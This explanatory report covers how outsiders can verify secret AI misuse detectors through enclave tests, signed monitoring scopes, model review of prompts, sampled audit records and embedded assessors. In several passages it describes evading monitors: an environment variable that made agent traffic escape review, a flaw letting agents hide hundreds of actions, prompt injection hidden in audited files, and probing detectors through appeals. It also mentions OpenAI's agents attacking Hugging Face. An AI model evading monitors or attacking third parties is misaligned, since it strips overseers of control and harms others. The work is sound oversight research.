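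The second protection was human review, in which Apple's staff would see that a protest photo was not an image of abuse and decline to report it. This is a real obstacle to a government that has corrupted only the lists, but it is much weaker against one that can pressure Apple itself, which is the case the critics had in mind.

The auditor could not settle the matter either. An audit of the kind Apple proposed would check how Apple built the rule, by confirming that the encrypted list was the overlap between the submitted lists, but it would not confirm that the images behind the list were illegal.

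Some of the strongest criticism came from Jonathan Mayer and Anunay Kulshrestha of Princeton University, who had spent years on a system nearly identical to Apple's and published a peer-reviewed paper about it. Engadget's *Researchers say they built a CSAM detection system like Apple's* quotes their conclusion that their own system "could be easily repurposed for surveillance and censorship".

Critics also questioned the error rates. Open Privacy's *ftpsi parameters* objects that outsiders knew nothing about the photos in Apple's main test, and that an algorithm designed for general images might not be equally accurate on every kind. A person with hundreds of similar photos might then have many false matches at once, and a calculation that assumes independent errors would no longer apply. Apple had also reserved the right to change the threshold after further testing, provided it kept the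 one-in-a-trillion limit. Users would see the new threshold but would still depend on Apple's measurements to know whether it was adequate.

Apple never deployed the scheme. In December 2022, The Verge, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had ended development.

### Public checks on a secret list

Mayer and Kulshrestha later worked on the problem they had warned about. *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2023) divides criticism of hash-matching systems into doubts about the list of hashes and doubts about the software that uses it. It presents three cryptographic protocols that let the public check more of the system while the list stays secret.

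With the first protocol, outside groups can certify that they approve the list, and anyone can verify that they did. A user who distrusts Apple might trust a child-safety charity and a civil-liberties group that have both approved it. This spreads trust over several organisations, but the outside groups still need some way to judge what is on the list.

The second protocol proves that a particular lawful picture is not on the list. A simple proof of absence uses a sorted list. If a service has committed to the sorted numbers 17, 42 and 88, it can show that 50 is missing by revealing that 42 and 88 are neighbours. But this discloses two entries, so a service with a secret list has to prove the same fact without showing them. Such a proof addresses the scope objection, because a newspaper could demand one for a famous protest photograph, but it helps only with pictures that somebody thinks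 to ask about.

The third protocol ensures that users eventually learn about false matches on their content. Users need this notification to challenge a decision, and it also gives the public a way to notice if false matches are more common than the company claims.

Scheffler and colleagues say the protocols are practical and compatible with existing designs for secret matching, but accept that technology alone cannot fully resolve either kind of doubt.

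The first and third ideas carry over fairly easily to a detector that reads text. Outside groups could approve a judging prompt after reading it in confidence, and a developer could promise to tell users about flags that turned out to be wrong. Proofs of absence carry over less well because a judging prompt, unlike a list of codes with a fixed number of entries, can flag conversations that nobody has written yet. A developer could prove that its detector does not flag one particular speech about an election, but a slightly different speech would need a new proof.

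## Technical checks on a detector that stays secret

People outside a company can check parts of a secret detector without reading it. Researchers have proposed four ways to do this, and each produces different evidence. Most of their work concerns AI models or source code, so some of it must be adapted for detectors.

| Method | What the outsider learns | What stays hidden | What the outsider has to trust |
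|---|---|---|---|
| Test inside an enclave | Error rates on the outsider's own test cases | The detector from the tester, and the test cases from the developer | The chip maker, and the realism of the test cases |
| Jointly signed scope | What the developer may look for | The conversations, and any prompt that is not in the signed document | The chip maker, and the model that enforces the scope |
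| Review by a trusted model | Short answers to questions about the secret prompt or code | The prompt and code themselves | The chip maker, and the reviewing model's judgement |
| Commitment and later sampling | Whether a random sample of past decisions came from the declared detector | The detector and the conversations | The setting where the checks run, and the completeness of the records |

### Testing inside an enclave

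In an ordinary outside test, either the auditor sends its test questions to the developer, who can then prepare for them, or the developer sends its system to the auditor, and the system may leak. An enclave lets them run the test without revealing the questions or the system to each other.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, describe a protocol for testing AI models this way:

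1. The enclave starts from a public program, creates a pair of keys, and publishes an attestation that covers the program and the public key.
2. The developer checks the attestation and sends the model, encrypted so that only the enclave can read it. The auditor does the same with its test code and data.
3. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, which keeps either side's code from interfering with the rest of the program, and produces one overall result.
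4. The enclave signs the result together with hashes of the model and the test, publishes all this in a transparency log, and shuts down.

The public sees the enclave's program, the hashes and the score, but not the model's weights or the test questions. When the developer later offers the model to users, another enclave compares the model's hash with the audited one and shuts down if they differ. Otherwise, each answer comes with a signed statement that links it to the model and its score.

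The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, without a graphics processor. It used the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, compressed to fit in memory. The prompts came from three public tests, 500 from each, covering general knowledge, news summarising and toxic conversations.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Accuracy on the knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
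| 4 processor cores, no enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| Graphics processor, no enclave, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

A token cost about 48 times as much in the enclave as on the graphics processor, mostly because the enclave had no graphics processor. The enclave itself reduced speed by only about 10%, but it needed a machine that cost twice as much. Schnabl and colleagues expected enclaves with graphics processors to bring the overhead down to about five times, and the slowdowns of 4–8% that others measured on the H100 suggest that it could be even lower.

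Everyone has to trust Amazon, which makes the enclave. The two sides could repeat the audit on other manufacturers' hardware, so each reader of the results can choose which attestation to believe. But this puts the secrets in more places, and a flaw in any of the enclaves could expose them.

A year later, much larger models could run in such a test. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a "clean room" that the enclave company Tinfoil set up with Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels. The auditor supplies the test, the developer supplies the weights and the software that runs them, and only the results of a computation they have both approved can leave. The trial ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight H200 graphics processors. The software could read the model's answers and also copy its activations, the internal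 numbers it computes while producing them.

Confidential mode slowed this kind of inspection by 33–38%, compared with 5–7% for ordinary use. Normally the main processor records the instructions that produce a token and has the graphics processor replay them with a single command. The inspection tool doesn't work during a replay, so the main processor has to send hundreds of separate instructions for each token, and encryption delays every one. Running the model without replay or the tool still gave a 33% slowdown, so the tool's copying accounted for little of it. Pour Demain measured the 33–38% slowdown, and Tinfoil, whose product the trial used, reported it. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, which proposes a similar design, says the enclave hardware is ready for production but the inspection layer still needs to be built and tested.

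In August 2026, two outside evaluators, AVERI and the Singapore AI Safety Institute, used enclaves to test Google's proprietary Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unpublished prompts, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, say that Google could not see the prompts and the evaluators could not see the model's weights. An earlier trial by Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute had used only public material, including the 2019 model GPT-2.

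Google also owned the cloud where the test ran, so the evaluators had to hide their prompts from the owner of the machines that held them. *Double Blind Evals* (2026), which explains the software used in such tests, states that the enclave's host gains only one special power, the ability to turn it off. This is true of the software, but a host who attaches a device to the memory bus may have other powers, and the evaluators had to trust Google not to do that.

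### What changes when the secret is a detector

To test the three-score detector, the developer would load its encrypted package of prompts, classifier, weights and threshold, and the auditor would load conversations labelled as harmful or innocent. Grading the detector is easier than grading a model because each answer is either a flag or no flag, but the two sides must first agree on what counts as harmful. If the auditor labels a request for a port scanner as an attack and the developer's policy permits it, the test will record a missed attack even though the detector did what its owner intended. A published list of forbidden conduct would prevent some of these disputes.

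The results need tighter limits than a model's score does. Suppose the auditor submits 200 harmful conversations and 800 innocent ones. A list of which ones the detector flagged would give the auditor up to 1,000 bits of information and a good picture of where the detector's boundary lies. The totals for harmful conversations caught and false alarms have only 161,001 possible combinations, so they carry at most about 17 bits. But an auditor who can repeat the test could add one conversation and see from the change in the totals whether the detector flagged it. The enclave should therefore accept only a few test sets, each with a minimum size, and refuse sets that are nearly identical.

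Detectors also need to be tested on more innocent conversations. If the detector catches 190 of the 200 attacks, its true detection rate is probably between 91% and 97%, which is precise enough for most purposes. But a false-alarm rate of 0.5% would produce only about four false alarms among 800 innocent conversations, too few to estimate the rate precisely. The auditor would need 20,000 innocent conversations to get about 100 false alarms. A judging model that processes about 940 conversations an hour in confidential mode would take about 21 hours to get through them.

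To test a detector that looks for patterns across many requests rather than in single conversations, the auditor would have to invent whole account histories, with plausible timing and a lot of ordinary work around the suspicious parts. Testing a probe that reads a model's activations would be even harder, because the monitored model would also have to run in the enclave, as GLM-5.1 did in Tinfoil's clean room.

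Schnabl and colleagues tie a model's score to its hash, and a developer could do the same with a detector's score and the commitment in its signed records. A developer that sees each score can try twenty versions and keep the one that happens to do best on the auditor's conversations, so the auditor has to replace some of those conversations regularly.

An auditor can also test for a hidden purpose by including innocent conversations about elections, strikes or religion. Any flags on these would need an explanation. However, the auditor has to think of the right subject. A prompt that flags every mention of one local newspaper would pass unless a test conversation happened to mention that newspaper.

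### A scope that both sides sign

The developer and the customer can instead agree beforehand on what the detector may look for, and have an enclave block anything else. In *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute*, both sign a document called a Plan that sets this scope, and neither can change it without a new signature from the other.

The Plan lists the permitted inputs, each step of the computation and the permitted outputs. A step is either a piece of code that both sides have signed word for word or a call to a named open model, with written rules that it must follow. Take a bank that agrees to monitoring for credential theft and nothing else. The procedure would go as follows:

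1. The bank and the developer sign the Plan. The enclave creates a key pair and publishes the public key with its attestation.
2. As conversations take place, the developer encrypts each one with the enclave's public key and stores only the encrypted copy, which it can't read.
3. When the developer wants to look for something, it sends the enclave a query, such as "find attempts to steal passwords".
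4. An open model in the enclave compares the query with the signed scope. It would reject a query about employees planning a strike, and the enclave would never run it on the conversations.
5. If the query passes, the enclave decrypts the conversations, runs the query and filters the result. Ordinary code, not a model, can enforce the limit on the output, for instance a single yes or no per run.

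The bank learns what the developer is allowed to look for and has the enclave's attestation that the agreed program enforces those limits. The developer gets its monitoring results without access to the conversations. The arrangement is intended to replace zero data retention for customers who want that level of privacy, although the new arrangement stores data. The private key is tied to one program on one chip, so a broken chip or a necessary security update could make all stored conversations unreadable unless the designers add a safe way to transfer the key.

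A customer who thinks a flag is wrong can appeal within a set period. The customer can submit a small correction to the data, such as fixing a typo, and show that the flag disappears. The customer can also propose a second question whose answer explains the flag, for example by showing that an apparent politician's name is the name of an internal product. The enclave evaluates both kinds of appeal under signed prompts, so the customer doesn't have to show the developer the conversation.

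The designers argue that a wrongly flagged person always has some evidence to offer, and that good appeals make it safe to use a more sensitive detector. This seems too optimistic. A security tester's authorisation may be in a contract that the enclave has never received. In the earlier example with 5,000 false flags, thousands of innocent people would also have to clear themselves, and a more sensitive detector would increase that number.

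Appeals also create a risk for a secret detector, because an attacker could use them to find a small edit that makes a flag disappear. The protocol therefore keeps a public, append-only ledger of rejected queries, appeals filed and appeals lost, with a few words summarizing each successful appeal, such as "Corrected a misspelled name." Someone searching for a way past the detector would leave a long series of failures, unlike an honest customer, who would occasionally win an appeal. The ledger doesn't stop the search, though, and other attackers can learn a little from the summaries about which changes work.

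A prototype runs the whole procedure in a real enclave. In its worked example, a user uploads her chat messages, and an AI company may ask only what proportion of the conversations are about work. The enclave sends the company totals but withholds any that cover fewer than three conversations. The prototype is only a demonstration, and anyone can sign in as either side and see both sides' data. A restart may also erase everything, and no hostile user has seriously tested it.

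### Private filters with small outputs

Both parties read the Plan, so nothing the developer puts in it stays secret from the bank. If the three-score detector's prompts and threshold of 0.70 are steps in the Plan, the bank's administrators can read them. The developer can avoid this by signing only a description of the scope and sending its detailed prompt as a private query. The bank then has to rely on the open model to detect a prompt that goes beyond the description.

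The protocol's designers also suggest that each side place its own secret program as a filter in front of the model. The filters are meant to guard against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a text to manipulate the model that reads it. Anyone can download an open model and practise on it until an injection works, but neither side can inspect the other's filter, so neither can practise against it. Each filter may read the data but not alter them, and may send out only a small amount of information.

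A misuse detector could run under the same restrictions. The bank and the developer would sign a Plan with a slot for a secret program that can read conversations, has no network connection and can output only a category and a severity. The bank would then know the most the program could reveal, even without knowing what it looked for.

That maximum can be large even when each signal is small. A signal with 50 possible values carries less than six bits, but a million conversations could together release almost 6 million bits, enough for the text of a long novel. The bank could insist on a limit of 100 flagged conversations a month, which would reduce the maximum to about 2,000 bits. But the detector would stop flagging conversations once it reached the limit, even in the middle of a large attack, and each flag could still single out a union organiser.

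Secret filters make more sense for prompt injection than for misuse in general. An injection filter has a narrow purpose, so if it flags an ordinary invoice, the customer can see that something is wrong. A detector for suspicious intent has a much vaguer purpose, so a customer would find it harder to tell an accidental error from a hidden instruction.

### A model that reads the secret prompt

Another option is to have an AI model examine the material that the outsider isn't allowed to see. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a capable model as the trusted third party between people who won't show each other their data. The parties agree on the model, its instructions, the inputs it may receive and the outputs it may produce. The model must not retain any of the data.

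In one example, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores its customers' data insecurely, and the company wants to protect its trade secrets. A model reads the company's code and database, and can answer only "YES" or "NO". In another example, an enclave's code is partly secret. A customer can't compare the secret part with published source code, so a public model reads that part during attestation and checks it against a list of the customer's concerns.

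This could suit a detector whose logic is a prompt in ordinary language. The model could read all 281 lines of a prompt like Apollo's and answer whether any of them tell the judge to flag something other than exposed credentials. The customer would get the answer and a signature showing which model gave it, and the prompt would stay in the enclave. A trained classifier needs tests instead, because a language model can learn almost nothing about what it flags from reading its parameters.

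Shumailov and colleagues call the result a "soft guarantee". A cryptographic proof establishes a statement with an exact meaning, such as that 100 is not negative. "This prompt stays within its scope" has no exact meaning, so nobody can prove that the model will always judge it correctly. One reader might take a clause about hostile language towards officials to mean threats, while another might take it to mean criticism. The clause's effect also depends on how the judging model interprets it, which the reviewing model can only predict.

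The reviewing model can also be wrong. Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to check whether 1,000 small networks were coloured so that no two connected points had the same colour. It was right only 35% of the time. That model is long out of date, and a short program does the task perfectly, so the result is weak evidence of what current models can do with a prompt. More capable models would make the guarantee stronger in practice, but it still wouldn't be a proof.

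*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes a working version built at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. An outsider sends true-or-false questions to an AI agent in an enclave. The agent can list, search and open the owner's files. It answers "true", "false", "unsure" or "error" without giving reasons. It records its reasoning in an encrypted report that only the owner can open, for instance to defend itself in court. The agent and the owner both sign a running hash of the files and messages they exchange, so neither can later deny what the agent saw.

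Rowstron tried this on the code of 21 published computer science papers, asking for example whether the code implemented the system the paper described. The agent could tell a paper's code from code that didn't belong to it. A detector's owner would also have to show that the files the agent checked were the ones in use, by matching their hash to the detector's commitment.

The number of questions limits how much an outsider can extract. Each question has four possible answers, so an answer carries at most two bits and 40 questions reveal at most 80. That is far less information than a long prompt contains, but more than enough to reveal the three weights and the threshold. To prevent this, a developer would have to approve the questions beforehand or keep the weights and threshold out of the files the agent can open.

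The prototype has a more serious weakness for this use. Small models can run entirely inside the enclave, but for harder questions the agent sends material to an outside model such as GPT or Gemini, which could reveal a developer's detection prompt to a competitor. Rowstron expects enclaves with graphics processors to solve this, and the GLM-5.1 trial suggests such enclaves can already hold a large enough model.

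Prompt injection is harder to solve. The owner supplies the files, and could include a line telling the agent to ignore violations. Rowstron accepts that the system can't prevent this, because the agent has to read the files to do its job. The signed hashes preserve evidence of the line, but the outsider can't see it unless a dispute forces the owner to open the record. One defence suggested for the signed-scope protocol is to approve several models and choose one at random for each run, so that an injection has to work on all of them. This makes cheating harder, but a developer can download every approved model and test injections on them for as long as it likes.

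### Checking a sample of past decisions

A test shows only how a detector behaved that day, and a review covers only the files the owner handed over. To find out what the detector did the rest of the time, an overseer can have the developer record every decision as it happens, in a form that can't be changed later. The overseer can then inspect a random sample of the records.

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya develops this idea for an AI treaty between rival states. Devices on the network cables record what a country's AI computers are doing. The other country receives only signed hashes of the records, which stay where they are. It later picks records at random, and their owner must enter them into a secure environment that checks them and releases only an answer in an agreed format. Cankaya describes the proposal as a working draft.

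For a detector, the records already exist if the enclave signs a hash of the package, the conversation and the signal each time the detector runs. At the end of the month, an overseer draws 300 record numbers, and the developer supplies the conversations and the package versions used. An enclave confirms that they match the hashes, runs the detector again and reports how many signals differ. The overseer sees neither the conversations nor the detector.

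Suppose that 1% of the month's decisions deviate from the declared detector, perhaps because the developer secretly used a lenient threshold for some customers. The chance that one random check misses them is 0.99, and the chance that 300 checks all miss them is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049.

The sample therefore has about a 95% chance of containing at least one deviation. That chance is nearly the same for 100,000 decisions as for 100 million, as long as the total is much larger than the sample.

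| Share of decisions that deviate | Chance that 300 checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Practically certain | 29 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 3% | 29,956 |

Sampling works well for finding deviations that happen regularly, but it is poor at finding an isolated one. If the developer changed one decision in a million, 300 checks would almost certainly miss it. Repeated sampling helps catch less frequent deviations. If the developer changed 0.1% of decisions, checking a new sample of 300 every month would have about a 97% chance of finding at least one case within a year. An overseer worried about special treatment could also draw a separate sample for each large customer.

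Cankaya argues that such a check can deter cheating even when it is far from certain to find it. A cheater has to escape detection every time, so cheating is not worthwhile once the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty for getting caught exceeds the expected gain. For a developer, the penalty would depend on what an overseer could do about a confirmed deviation, and the check would not deter cheating if the overseer could do nothing.

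The developer must publish the hashes before it learns which records the overseer will choose. Otherwise, it could prepare correct records for only those. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs (2026)* applies this rule to AI services that might secretly substitute another model. The provider commits to a trace of the model's internal features before the customer asks to see any of it. The paper tests this on models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. It also reports that AFTUNE, a related system that records traces and rechecks some of them in an enclave, adds 14–83% to the running cost. Rerunning 300 conversations out of a million would cost a detector's owner very little by comparison, though signing and storing all the records would add to that cost.

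The original signal and the rerun can differ even if nobody cheated. The judging model might score the same conversation at 0.71 one day and 0.69 the next, on either side of the threshold. If honest reruns disagree 2% of the time, an overseer should expect about six differences in 300 checks. Cheating on another 1% would raise that to about nine, which could easily happen by chance. The developer can reduce the noise by fixing the model's random choices and using exact arithmetic, or the overseer can ignore small differences in the total score. Cankaya also wants the parties to agree in advance on how to investigate a mismatch, so that a cheat can't dismiss every mismatch as a malfunction and an honest error doesn't end the agreement.

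The conversations must also still exist. Under Anthropic's 30-day rule, the overseer would have to draw the sample before the records are deleted. If the customer holds the conversations, the customer would have to supply them and might refuse. Counting every missing conversation as a failed check would discourage the developer from discarding unfavorable ones, but it would also penalize the developer for a customer's refusal.

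### The detector that nobody declared

All four methods start from a detector that the developer has declared, so an undeclared one on another machine would not affect their results. It is fairly easy to show that the declared detector ran, but none of the methods alone solves the completeness problem of showing that nothing else ran.

Encrypted storage doesn't solve this problem either. In the signed-scope protocol, the developer can't read the stored conversations, but it has the readable text before it encrypts them. At that point it could keep a copy or send one to an undeclared detector.

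Keeping readable text inside enclaves from start to finish makes it harder to run a second, undeclared detector. Gloria Z suggests requiring every run of an AI model to go through declared access controls, safety filters and logging. If the customer encrypts its requests for an attested enclave, and the enclave's public code passes them only to the model and the declared detector, a second detector would receive no readable text. This protects only requests that go through that enclave. It also requires all the code that handles the text to be open to inspection, except for secret packages with strictly limited outputs.

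Another possible check is to account for computing power, which Cankaya includes among the defences against hidden workloads. If the declared work explains nearly everything a data centre's chips did, little capacity is left for anything else. That may work against secretly training a large model, but a detector can be very small. A classifier with 100 million parameters needs roughly a thousandth as much computing power per token as a model with 100 billion, so its use could easily fall within the margin of error.

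An on-site auditor might find a second detector by tracing where the conversations go, but would have to return regularly because the developer could add one after the visit. Customers could also demand that every warning or suspension cite a signed record from the declared detector. An action without such a record would suggest that another detector, or a person, had read the conversation. This requirement would not expose a detector whose owner collected the results without acting on them.

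## Auditors with privileged access and the law on disclosure

Tests and samples can't reveal an undeclared detector, but someone with access to the company's code and staff might find it. The same person could read the secret prompts and thresholds and tell the public whether they are acceptable, without publishing them. The Dutch court found this kind of safeguard lacking in the SyRI case. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls it an "embedded assessment" when independent evaluators get much the same access as an employee to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices. The paper points out that inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

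Outside evaluation of AI has mostly been limited to testing models. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defined third-party assessments as model evaluations that check claims about capabilities and safeguards. Evaluators usually ran these tests from their own offices by sending prompts to a model before its release.

### What insiders have found

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, made the first embedded assessment of a large AI developer's internal systems in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Charnock and colleagues describe one flaw METR found. Changing a single environment variable, a setting that programs read when they run, made Anthropic's software misclassify internal agent traffic, so the monitors were much less likely to examine it. METR called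 the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

A similar flaw could keep conversations from reaching the three-score detector. Counting the detector's signed records might show that some conversations were missing, but someone who can read the routing code can also find out why.

METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to review OpenAI's internal monitoring between 21 July and 11 August. The researchers could examine internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the researchers it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production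 safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

Being on site doesn't guarantee a thorough review. When METR and Redwood investigated the July attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face, they had six days at OpenAI and couldn't query the model involved. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described in their report as "significantly worse" than that of human researchers, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). A detector's prompt is far easier to review, since one person can read 281 lines in an hour. Searching a large company's code for a second, undeclared detector is more like the Hugging Face investigation, because there is much more material to review.

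Government institutes have also had some privileged access. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes joint work with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute, which included attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, which helped its team understand the system's architecture. The team later found two security vulnerabilities and combined them with an attack that hijacks the agent. The combined attack bypassed several AI-based protections and succeeded about half the time. Knowing how a system's parts fit together can therefore help evaluators a great deal, even if they haven't read every prompt.

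### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced embedded assessments by Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that they support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement under which it accepted independent assessments of its safety controls. The blogger thezvi reproduces much of the announcement in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

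| Assessor | What it examines | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, and two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Samples of transcripts, model versions and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, without payment |
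| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

OpenAI says these first assessments focus on models during training and internal use. Detectors that monitor customers are therefore not the main subject. METR may also assess OpenAI's monitors more broadly, but the two organizations had not yet agreed on the scope.

It is unclear whether any of the four will read a detector's prompts or thresholds. OpenAI's list of what assessors may receive includes source code and "monitoring systems", either of which could contain them, but the list doesn't mention prompts or thresholds, and each assessor gets only what its evaluation needs. Apollo Research has the strongest reason to ask for them, because one of the four questions in its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) is whether the reasoning behind a model's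 attempt to subvert its controls would be detectable. That would be easier to answer with access to the monitor's instructions.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which its staff will work at OpenAI on devices OpenAI provides. They can use a handful of models, including at least one unreleased model, and read the models' unedited reasoning, selected internal tests, and a large number of old transcripts. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

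OpenAI must approve each member of the team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce first raises the matter with its contact at OpenAI. It can then go to the company's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also approach the committee directly.

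### What the assessors may publish

Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete findings.

Apollo's terms, as thezvi quotes them, allow OpenAI to request the removal of confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but OpenAI can't request removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI employees only if it can establish the information independently or if OpenAI provides a "formal attestation", which here means a statement from the company rather than a chip's signature. If OpenAI declines to provide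 one, Apollo can disclose that it declined.

These rights are stronger than those in several earlier arrangements. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies shared non-public information about how they monitored AI internally and decided how much of it METR could disclose. In June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's entire post on the model GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). In the review of monitoring that summer, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

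Suppose an assessor with Apollo's publication rights read the three-score detector and found that its threshold of 0.70 was too strict for professional security testers. OpenAI could ask the assessor to remove the number and the examples that showed this, but not the conclusion. Readers would learn the conclusion and know that some of the evidence was missing. They probably can't expect much more when a detector has to stay secret.

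### Disputes over independence

Many researchers objected that these terms fall well short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Transluce itself says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages.

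Apollo may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches its team, the team must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation. These rules seriously weaken a search for an undeclared detector, because the engineer who knows about it may not be on the approved list and may not want the company to know about the conversation. OpenAI had also recently fired three safety employees, apparently over information they shared in an outside safety collaboration, and thezvi warns that the dismissals, justified or not, could discourage others from speaking.

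OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical feasibility, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable.

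Mother Jones also criticises OpenAI's power to approve the members of some teams. This power has a respectable precedent in nuclear inspections, where countries must consent to the individual inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency sends, partly to protect industrial secrets. However, a developer has much more control over what inspectors find if it chooses them, the staff they meet and the documents they read than if it only vets them.

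Some assessors also have commercial interests. Apollo sells a tool for monitoring agents, so knowledge of OpenAI's monitors could be useful to its business. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. Neither fact shows that an assessment will be biased, but the public needs to know about such interests because it has to take the assessor's word for whatever it can't see. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

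In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators, an arrangement that Charnock and colleagues describe as ongoing. Ongoing access matters because a developer can change its detector the day after a six-week assessment ends. But a voluntary arrangement can end early, and Charnock and colleagues mention exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw before the evaluators publish. A developer whose assessor had found a prompt about political opinions could use such a clause to end the assessment and keep the finding private.

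### Each reader is another possible leak

AI companies worry that evaluators could take proprietary information to competitors, and a detector's secrets are small enough to remember. How much the assessors add to the risk depends on how many people know the secret already. Suppose that each person who knows the detection logic has a 1% chance of leaking it within a year, independently of the others. If 50 employees know it, the chance of at least one leak is

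1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39.5%.

Six assessors would raise this to about 43%. If only five employees knew the logic, the same six assessors would more than double the chance, from 4.9% to 10.5%. The 1% is invented, but the comparison suggests that a developer has a weak excuse for keeping assessors away from a widely shared prompt. The excuse is better for a closely guarded threshold, which the developer could show to one assessor instead of six.

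Charnock and colleagues collect precautions from other fields. In American patent cases, experts may inspect an opponent's source code on secured computers but can't take copies, and the other side logs every inspection. For a year after supervising a bank, certain senior examiners can't accept paid work from it. An assessor under similar restrictions could be a smaller risk than an employee who is free to join a competitor. At OpenAI in the summer, researchers from METR and Redwood had escorts and used company devices that never left the premises.

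A court could also order an assessor to hand over written notes or a report that lists a detector's blind spots. A federal court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. An assessor can reduce the risk of exposing the detector by leaving exact thresholds and wording out of the notes, but the findings would then be harder to defend if the developer disputed them.

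### Signing the detector's hash

An assessor's report describes the detector as it was on the day of the review. A customer whose conversation is flagged two months later needs to know whether the same detector is still running. An enclave's signed records can show this. The following hypothetical design combines the two methods.

1. The developer publishes a salted commitment to version 12 of the detector. On site, it shows the assessor the prompts, weights, threshold and salt.
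2. The assessor recomputes the commitment from these files with a program that the assessor has checked. Otherwise, the developer could show the assessor a harmless prompt alongside the hash of a different one.
3. The assessor reads the prompt, tests the detector and writes a short public statement, such as "This version looks only for credential theft." The assessor signs the statement, the commitment and an expiry date with a private key that the developer doesn't have, and publishes them in a transparency log.
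4. When the detector runs, the enclave includes the commitment in its signed record of each decision.
5. The customer checks the enclave's attestation and both signatures, and confirms that the commitment in the record is the one the assessor signed.

Signatures from the chip and the assessor give the customer evidence that the detector that ran on the conversation is the one the assessor approved. The customer needs both because the chip can't determine what a prompt is for and the assessor isn't present when the detector runs. Only the statement and the signed commitment have to leave the developer's offices.

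Frequent updates would be awkward because a developer may change its threshold within days of an attack, while an assessor may need weeks for a full review. The assessor could approve the prompts and a range of thresholds, say 0.65 to 0.75, and the loader could reject any value outside it. Putting the range in the public loader would reveal too much, so it should be in the encrypted package, with its own commitment that the assessor also signs. For a new prompt, the assessor could read only the changes and rerun the tests. The rules could also allow an urgent version to run without approval for up to seven days. The log would show if a developer used this exception every week.

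Approvals should also expire, perhaps after three months, which would fit the quarterly public reports that Charnock and colleagues recommend. If the developer cut off the assessor's access, the assessor could not renew the approval, and customers would notice when it lapsed. The developer would therefore find it harder to end an inconvenient assessment quietly.

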